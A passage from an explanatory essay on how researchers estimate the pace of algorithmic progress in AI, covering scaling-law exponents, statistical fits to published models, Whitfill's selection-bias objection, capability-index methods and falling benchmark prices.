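The zero assumes that the factor of 2, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies, is the same at every scale. The evidence for this is mixed. Clark and colleagues found that the benefit of adding experts diminishes as models grow, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this analysis used a fixed number of training tokens and may have underestimated the benefit. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that Krajewski and colleagues (2024) predicted the opposite, an advantage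 over dense models that widens with the training budget. If that prediction is right, progress against dense transformers is above zero, though it would still differ from progress against LSTMs.

A figure such as "efficiency triples every year" is therefore incomplete without a reference algorithm and the amount of compute used each year. Two researchers who choose these differently can report very different rates and both be correct. A fast rate measured against an old baseline also does not show that developers are improving on current methods. In the invented example, comparing each year's method with the previous year's at the same scale would show a single jump when the developer adopted the new method and no progress after that.

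Such a rate is also a poor guide for anyone whose compute follows a different path. A university group that trains at $10^{18}$ FLOP every year would gain nothing from the hypothetical innovation, because the curves cross at that amount of compute, while a company moving from $10^{21}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP would see a large and growing benefit.

### Whether architecture changes the exponent

How often gains grow in this way depends on how often a new design changes the exponent, and for years the usual view was that it seldom does. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affected its loss for a given number of parameters. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies, Hestness et al. (2017) and Bansal et al. (2022), that compared architectures or optimizers and found little change in the exponents.

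There was a theoretical reason to expect this. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) tied the exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples vary. A network predicts a new example by relying on similar ones it has seen. If examples vary in $d$ ways, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or about 1,000 times as many for ten dimensions. Error therefore falls slowly, with an exponent proportional to $1/d$, and a better architecture does not change $d$. In experiments, Bahri and colleagues found that switching datasets or adding noise to the inputs strongly affected the exponent. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) adds that the exponent seems not to depend on network size, provided the network is large enough.

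A related theory starts from the observation that some patterns in data are common and many are rare. A model learns the common ones first, so further progress depends on how quickly the frequencies of the rarer ones decline. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes this decline with a single number, the tail index, and uses it to predict the exponent on data. For a tail index of 1.5, the predicted exponent is 0.333, and the measured value was 0.340. Across five distributions, the average error was about 0.015. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but they do not test whether rival architectures share an exponent on compute.

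*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and proposes that even the data seldom affects the exponents, because generic features of language models fix them. One such feature is softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. New architectures and better data would then change only the constants. Data selection could produce gains that grow with scale if the data sets the exponent, but not if the exponent is universal.

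Several studies have found gains that do depend on scale. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of recorded speech. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the compute exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Both approached the same irreducible loss, as the derivation of $f(C)$ assumes. The exponents imply that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 2.9-fold with every thousandfold rise in compute. Gundlach and colleagues later found that transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on text, but they found almost no difference in scaling between early and modern transformers.

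A result from Kaplan and colleagues suggests why the LSTM falls behind. Their LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but were worse than transformers on later ones, where the LSTM's fixed-size summary must cover more text. A larger transformer can use more of its capacity for distant context.

*Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists further cases. Tay and colleagues (2023) trained different language-model architectures under matched conditions and found that their ranking changed with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) studied networks that predict the forces between atoms and found that building in physical symmetries changed the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute.

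The most direct recent challenge comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that the exponent can change within the transformer family. Their strongest method starts training with a shallow network and adds layers partway through, so the extra depth is available late in training, when they expect the network to learn more complex patterns. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match it at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. They project that it would need 2.7 times as much at $10^{25}$ FLOP. A smaller change, which normalizes the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an early block, gave a 1.25-fold compute gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and this gain also grew with scale.

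These effects are modest. If both designs have the same irreducible loss, the growth from 1.55 to 2.7 over five orders of magnitude implies an exponent only about 5% larger. Chen and colleagues checked the fitted curve with a run at eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, and the loss matched their prediction. However, the projection to $10^{25}$ FLOP extends to more than 8,000 times the compute of that run.

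Tuning is the main reason the dispute is hard to settle. If an architecture is tuned well at small scale but badly at large scale, its measured exponent will be too low. The opposite mistake makes its curve look too steep. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the batch size and learning rate lowered the loss considerably in small runs but only slightly in large ones, so the untuned curve had been too steep. Chen and colleagues found changes that they argue earlier studies missed by not fitting separate scaling rules for each architecture. The same concern applies in reverse to LSTMs, since researchers have spent far less effort learning how to scale them than learning how to scale transformers.

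Comparing exponents across studies does not solve this problem. Porian and colleagues' transformers had compute exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, while Hoffmann and colleagues' had 0.154, with a different tokenizer and different data. That gap is larger than the one Droppo and Elibol found between LSTMs and transformers within a single study. The evidence for a change in exponent is strongest for the move from LSTMs to transformers, where two groups found a change in different kinds of data. The evidence for changes within the transformer family is newer, and the effect is much smaller.

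Even where exponents differ, the reason may partly be what developers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stagnate however much the algorithms improved. But the paper points out that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips stayed scarce, they might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

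## Statistical studies of published models, 2012 to 2023

Most early estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress came from models that other people had already published. This approach works best where many groups report results on the same test for years. Image recognition had such results first, and researchers later adapted the methods developed there to language models.

### Compute needed to match AlexNet

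In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, more accurately than any earlier system. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They trained popular open-source designs and counted the compute each used to reach the target.

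AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images, at about 0.77 billion FLOP per image. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, took 4 passes at about 0.39 billion. (These figures leave out the backward calculation, which raises both costs by the same factor.) The ratio is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.77}{4 \times 0.39} \approx 44$$

The compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law, the traditional pace of hardware improvement, would have cut costs 11-fold in that time.

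The figure of 44 depends on several choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of the target after 62 passes through the training data, and measuring from that point would lower the gain to 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning rate schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency of the later designs by a factor of 2 to 4 but hardly changed their final accuracy. A better design can also look less efficient when the accuracy target is low. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's level.

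Hernandez and Brown thought 44 was more likely too low than too high, because it counts savings only after a capability exists. It therefore omits the compute AlexNet saved compared with scaling up earlier methods to match it. However, the count covers only the final training run, so it also omits the compute used in the automated design search that produced much of EfficientNet's advantage.

### A statistical model of ImageNet results

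Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did not retrain anything. They collected the accuracy, training compute, dataset size and publication year of more than 100 published ImageNet models and fitted a formula to them:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D)$$

$P$ is the share of images for which the model's first guess is correct. In this formula $C$ stands for effective compute and $D$ for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns each into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two numbers multiply, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. Time enters as an addition to each. For compute, the fit gave

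$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \ln(\text{compute})$$

where compute is a multiple of AlexNet's. One year of progress adds 0.159 to $C$, as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute would, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to 100 randomly resampled versions of the data, a technique called bootstrapping that shows how far an estimate depends on which models happen to be in the dataset. The average halving time was 9 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months. In yearly terms, efficiency improved about 2.5-fold, but anything from 1.4-fold to 10-fold was consistent with the data. The effect of time on data efficiency was too small to distinguish from zero.

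Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies inside that interval. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to AlexNet's low accuracy, since measured progress depends heavily on the accuracy target. In their calculations, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% first-guess accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%. Early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so any method that reaches it looks far more efficient.

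They also assumed a constant rate of improvement from year to year, because the data were too sparse to support anything more detailed. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu divided the improvement in accuracy among compute, data and algorithms with Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over the possible orders of adding the causes. Ho and colleagues later used the same method. As an invented example with only two causes, suppose that an old classifier mislabels 40% of images and a new one mislabels 18%. More compute alone would have reduced the old error rate to 24%, and better algorithms alone to 30%.

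| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then algorithms | 40 − 24 = 16 points | 24 − 18 = 6 points |
| Algorithms first, then compute | 30 − 18 = 12 points | 40 − 30 = 10 points |
| Average | 14 points (64%) | 8 points (36%) |

Three causes have six possible orders, and the average includes all of them. The intermediate cases are hypothetical. Nobody trained a 2012 design with the compute of 2021, for example, so the fitted formula has to predict how well it would have done. Any error in the formula carries over into the shares.

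Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a design from a few years later. The algorithmic share fell to 25% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a much larger model. Over the longest span, from AlexNet to the vision transformer ViT-e, algorithms accounted for 42%, compute for 44% and data for 15%. They concluded that algorithms and compute had mattered about equally, with algorithms more important in the early years.

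### Extending the method to language

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 230 models had all the information needed for the analysis, which used at most three models from any one paper so that a few prolific groups would not dominate. Each model had a score on at least one of three standard text collections, Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, the last two of which consist of Wikipedia articles. The score was perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

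They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{g_D t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. The main version omits the irreducible loss $E$ because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely. $A$ and $B$ differ between the three text collections, but the exponents and rates of progress are the same for all three.

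A newer model therefore behaves like an older one with more parameters and more text. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add up. Each rate equals the yearly shrinkage of its term divided by that term's exponent. With the values that Ho and colleagues first estimated,

$$g_N + g_D = \frac{0.004}{0.068} + \frac{0.036}{0.040} \approx 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96$$

and the halving time is $\ln 2 / 0.96$, or about 0.72 years. Across resampled versions of the data, the median was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency on this estimate improved about 2.7-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.4.

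In this calculation, nearly all of the progress comes from using data better, but the evidence for that split is weak. Neither the yearly rate for parameters nor the one for data differs significantly from zero on its own. In the resampled fits, a higher rate for parameters usually came with a lower one for data, so their sum varied much less than either rate. Ho has since written that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters.

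The choice of formula mattered less than one might expect. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Combining the ten best variants gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler check that doesn't use the formula. They looked for later models that matched an earlier model's perplexity and compared the compute. In the paper's final version, the halving time was 11.7 months for models at the level of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and 16.6 months for a second reference model. Each figure rests on a handful of models. Both fall within the wide interval from the statistical fits but are longer than the central estimate.

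### The 22,000-fold total

Applied to the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate implies that better methods improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for about 58% of this growth and algorithms for 42%.

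A total compounded over nine years is very sensitive to the yearly rate. The figure of 22,000 corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months. The total would be about 7,400 with a halving time of 8.4 months, the preferred estimate in the same version of the paper, and about 190 with one of 14.3 months.

No pair of models in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. One explanation from Ho and colleagues, which would not undermine the estimate, is that early researchers could not afford training runs large enough to waste that much compute. But they also warn that some older methods stop helping in large runs and that some newer ones help little in small runs. They write that their work does not provide compelling evidence that applying every modern method at once could shrink a training run by such a factor. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold figure from experiments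 on individual innovations.

### Why compute came out ahead

Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for pairs of well-known models, this time for the drop in perplexity. The results below come from the peer-reviewed version of their paper. The algorithmic column covers only more efficient use of data, because the contribution from more efficient use of parameters was almost always zero. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

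| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Larger models and more data both require more compute, so the first two columns together show the contribution of scaling. Scaling contributed more than algorithms in every pair. Across the comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

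The smallest algorithmic shares are partly due to the short time between the models compared. The 2018 transformer and GPT-2 appeared about a year apart, so the assumed algorithmic trend had little time to accumulate, while OpenAI greatly increased both model size and data. The shares also describe improvements in perplexity, on which early language models had the most room to improve. They don't measure each factor's contribution to skills such as programming.

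To test whether algorithmic research had slowed, Ho and colleagues allowed the estimated rate of progress to change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. The later rate was somewhat higher in every case, but the difference was large only for the 2017 cutoff, and they did not regard it as strong evidence of acceleration. Their data were too noisy to rule out a modest change in either direction.

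### The transformer's share

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a constant to the formula that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The dataset contained 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. In the peer-reviewed version, the transformer reduced loss by 5.4%, and the older designs would need 9.6 times as much compute to match that reduction (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). An earlier version estimated 7.2 times. On a logarithmic scale, the 9.6-fold gain is about 23% of the total algorithmic gain since 2014, or nearly two years of average progress.

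Direct comparisons on a single task can give larger numbers. Hernandez and Brown estimated that a transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from three years earlier, to translate English into French equally well. They estimated a ninefold reduction in compute compared with GNMT, a stronger recurrent system from one year earlier. The estimate of 9.6 averages over many recurrent networks of different quality, on tests that may not have used passages long enough to show the transformer's main advantage.

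A 5.4% reduction in loss is equivalent to almost ten times the compute only because the fitted curve is so flat. The curve implies that loss falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.025}$, where $C$ is training compute. Small inconsistencies in how researchers measured perplexity can therefore look like large differences in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Undoing some odd formatting in WikiText-103 lowers it by about as much, and splitting words into fragments lowered it by 30% in one recurrent network.

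These one-off differences mostly add noise. They would bias the trend only if evaluation methods became steadily more favourable, and Ho and colleagues doubt that such a drift could produce 10% a year. Correcting for vocabulary size barely changed their result. The length of the passages that models process is a larger concern. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages was 10–60% as large as that from algorithmic progress. Whether to count this as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition, since techniques such as FlashAttention made longer passages practical.

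### Revised data and a wider interval

Before the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues rechecked their dataset and corrected errors. The preferred formula then gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining the different formulas gave 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. They also lowered their estimate of the gain from Chinchilla's proportions from between 2 and 4 to between 1.25 and 1.6.

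The published abstract rounds the combined halving time to about 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Halving every 22 months means a 1.5-fold gain each year, and halving every 2 months means a 64-fold gain. Epoch AI now gives the study's result as a 3-fold gain each year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 that comes from these rounded figures. The upper end is sensitive to rounding, because the unrounded 1.7 months would make it about 130. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in the interval and say they report them for transparency.

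Parker Whitfill, an outside researcher, also found a bug in the study's code. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the bug did not change the numbers much.

### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill's other, more serious criticism is that the augmented scaling law gives every developer the same quality of methods on a given date, so that a university group and a leading company differ only in scale. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) adds a hidden term to the formula to represent differences in the quality of developers' methods. The term would only add noise if it were unrelated to scale, but the two are probably related, because developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods perform in small experiments.

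If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, their low losses come partly from the data and partly from the methods. A fit that doesn't account for these differences in methods attributes the whole improvement to the data, so it overstates the benefit of scale and understates the rate of algorithmic progress.

The opposite is also possible. A company whose methods are good enough to lead the market with a modest training run has less reason to pay for a huge one, while a rival with weaker methods needs a larger run to compete. Large runs then look less effective than they are, and the fit overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill does not claim to know which pattern is more common.

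Whitfill used a simulation to illustrate the size of the problem. He took the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and generated artificial losses in which data efficiency improved by exactly 45% a year, measured as a logarithmic growth rate. The standard fit returned 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions against taking these exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

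One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. In controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed and hidden quality cannot vary, the exponent on data is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the published rate may be about nine times too high. The factor of nine applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so a tripling every year would become growth of about 13% a year.

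Whitfill notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and his equations suggest that selection cannot account for the whole gap. In those equations, selection changes how much of the yearly fall in loss is attributed to growing datasets and how much to the passage of time, but it doesn't change the total. With Ho and colleagues' estimates, that total is 0.036 plus 0.04 times the growth rate of data. If the true exponent were 0.37, data growth of only about 12% a year would explain the entire fall. Leading developers expanded their training sets far faster than that, so an exponent of 0.37 would mean that algorithms had been getting worse. The calculation leaves out model size, as Whitfill does, but it makes it hard to believe that selection alone made the estimated exponent nine times too low.

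Ho and colleagues explain the low exponent differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. In that range, the flat curve that Kaplan and colleagues found is hard to distinguish from the steeper one that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues also checked whether leaving out the irreducible loss had lowered the exponents, and found very similar values when they included it.

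The direction of the bias also affects the comparison with compute. If the fit understates the returns to scale, compute contributed even more than the Shapley values indicate. But if the best developers also ran the largest training runs, some of the gains attributed to compute came from algorithms.

Ho now calls the assumption of equal quality across developers "clearly false" and describes the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold each year. His best guess for training as a whole, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. This is a personal judgement drawn from many kinds of evidence, and it covers more than the pre-training gains that the 2024 study measured. He relies partly on the fact that several methods give similar estimates, but most of them use published models and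 share the weakness that Whitfill identified, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Whitfill suggests two ways around the problem. Researchers can run experiments in which they assign the method and the compute themselves, or they can look for an outside event that changed how much compute some developers had without affecting the quality of their methods. A supply disruption that hit only some companies might work, but this literature does not yet include such a study of language models.

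### One trend for every scale

The augmented law also assumes that a year of progress improves efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. If a single method's advantage grew as developers enlarged their runs, that growth would appear in the fit as an effect of time.

Ho and colleagues also tested versions of their model with exponents that could vary, including some that changed over time. These explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in results not used to fit them, compared with about 91% for the preferred version. The published record up to 2023 is therefore not enough to determine whether better methods only shifted the scaling curve or also made it steeper.

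## Estimates from recent models and from falling prices

The data behind Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of about 3 times a year stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training. For more recent models, researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They need each model's scores, release date and estimated training compute.

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI divides the methods for estimating algorithmic progress into "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". The first approach tracks how the minimum compute needed for a fixed capability falls over time. It requires few assumptions, but each line is usually based on a handful of models. The statistical approach fits a formula to many models at once, as the 2024 study did. It makes better use of the data, but the result can be badly wrong if the formula has the wrong mathematical form.

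### Fitting capability to compute and date

A single benchmark is rarely useful for more than a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and four co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind get around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a\,(S - d)\big)$$

$S$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The slope $a$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models with scores on several benchmarks connect the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be compared even when a single benchmark is too easy or too hard for either. The team fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put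 GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of this measure.

The team then related capability to training compute $C$:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

Here $k$ is the return to compute, and $b$ stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

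Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. The team used three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. They then worked out $b$ for the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year:

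$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

The main result is therefore a sixfold improvement in efficiency each year. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better algorithms and data explain roughly half of the rise.

The sixfold estimate has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because $k$ is so uncertain. Llama gives a rate of 5 and Llama 2 a rate of 4, but Llama 3.1, with a $k$ of only 0.12, gives 20. A low $k$ raises the estimate because it means that algorithms account for more of the growth in capability and that each unit of that growth is equivalent to more compute. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

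Other versions of the calculation gave the following rates.

| Version | Times per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 6 | 1–50 |
| Models with the highest $b$, rather than the highest capability | 9 | 3–40 |
| Distilled models included | 5 | 2–40 |
| $k$ from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| $k$ from all models, models with the highest $b$ | 3.5 | 2.6–4.8 |
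| Ordinary regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |

Estimating $k$ from all models biases the rate downwards. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the gains from those methods. The ordinary regression controls for the release date to separate the two effects, but compute and date rise together so closely that the data barely determine how much each contributes. The intervals of 2.6–4.8 and 7–40 do not overlap, so the choice of estimation method matters more here than the sampling error they measure.

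All these versions keep $k$ the same over time, so the formula is misspecified if new methods also raise the return to compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. Algorithmic progress is likewise the growth in capability left after accounting for compute.

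### Finding the least compute for a fixed capability

Ho's team also estimated the rate of progress from trend lines on a graph. In each band of capability 0.3 units wide, they started with the first model and followed the later ones that set new records for low compute. Ten bands gave rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold. The two highest rates, 400 and 300, come from overlapping bands that share two-thirds of their range, so they hardly count as separate evidence. The team considers the method "quite unreliable" and reports it only as a check.

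One comparison shows how it goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in one month, continued for a year, would be

$$5^{12} \approx 244 \text{ million}$$

The fivefold gap came from a difference in efficiency between two companies that happened to release their models close together, not from an improvement discovered in that month. Raising the ratio to the twelfth power also magnifies any error in the compute estimates. If GPT-5 had used a quarter of Grok 4's compute instead of a fifth, the annual figure would fall to 17 million.

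Aaron Scher nevertheless makes this approach his main one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He measures catch-up progress and argues that distilled models belong in the data, since developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. He measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and sets thresholds five points apart. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, using releases from March 2023 to September 2025.

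At the median threshold, the compute required fell 16-fold each year, halving every 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the rates on a logarithmic scale, using weights he chose himself, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The rates at individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year.

The higher figure depends heavily on the threshold of 45 points, where the rate was 30,000. That threshold has about an eighth of the total weight, and leaving it out lowers the average from 57 to 25. Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. This is another gap too large to be explained by a week of research.

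One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were the main cause of the result. Many observers believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the two models easy to match with less compute. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought that a method with such scattered results could not be trusted.

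The objection is stronger for less certain data. When Scher added models with rougher compute estimates, Grok 4 entered the dataset, and one threshold, which he had given no weight, produced a rate of about $3 \times 10^{16}$ a year. Scher and the critic disagreed less about the pace of progress. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for one high score, and the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold. Scher's 80% interval for catch-up progress in general is 2 to 200.

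Scher also compared two models from one developer, which removes some of the differences between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve 40-fold in a year. The newer model reasons at length before answering, and the extra text made it more expensive to run than its larger predecessor. But the base versions of the two models, which have no post-training, were about equally capable, so longer reasoning cannot account for the whole reduction in training compute.

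### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing a single pair of models is much more informative when they were released several years apart. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Both took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

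To express the higher score as a compute saving, Epoch AI used the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. This shows how many times GPT-3's compute those models would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. If that multiple is $R$ and the releases are 5.2 years apart, then

$$\text{yearly rate} = R^{1/5.2}$$

Epoch AI estimates a rate of 2 to 5 times a year, which corresponds to an $R$ between about 40 and 4,300. Converting to a yearly rate reduces a hundredfold uncertainty in the total to a 2.5-fold uncertainty, whereas for GPT-5 and Grok 4 it widened the uncertainty.

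This comparison covers only one pair of models and one test. It may understate progress, because the later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, and the fitted line includes the gains from both as if they came from compute alone. It may also overstate progress, because gpt-oss-20b can use extra compute to reason when it answers, which training FLOP don't include.

Ho gives weight to such long comparisons in his best guess of 10 times a year, but he finds that rate hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times as efficient. Both are transformers, and Ho doubts that their architectural differences could explain such a large gain. He suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the rest. His essay also lists an estimate by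 Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of individual companies, which earlier models assumed did not exist. It estimates that shared improvements raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. The shared gains amount to a factor of about 2 a year if they took three years, or 2.7 if they took two. The compute that different developers needed for the same capability varied by up to a factor of 61. The shared rate is lower than most estimates, but it leaves out methods that a company kept to itself, so a leading developer may have improved faster. The large gaps between developers also help to explain the extreme rates from lines on a graph, because a line from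 an inefficient company's model to an efficient one's measures the gap between them as if it were progress.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, still gives a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6 times a year.

### The price of a given benchmark score

Prices are a separate check because companies publish them, while few publish their training compute. But prices reflect the cost of running a model, so any efficiency gain they show is mainly in inference.

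A price per token can mislead. A reasoning model may charge little for each token and use many more of them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the cheapest provider. They covered three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). For each one they fitted

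$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

where $s$ is the score as a proportion and $t$ is time in years. The coefficient $\beta_2$ shows how the price changes when the score stays the same. A value of −1.95, for example, would mean a sevenfold fall each year. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cared about that benchmark would have no reason to choose the others.

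The price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. With all models included, the decline was almost a factor of 2 smaller. The price fell much faster for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the top score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The SWE-bench result is the least certain because it rests on 19 models.

Part of the decline comes from competition rather than efficiency, since a company can cut its price when a rival appears even if its own costs are unchanged. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many firms can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the model costs to run. Dividing the rate of price decline for closed models by the rate for open ones gives an estimate of how much falling profit margins contributed.

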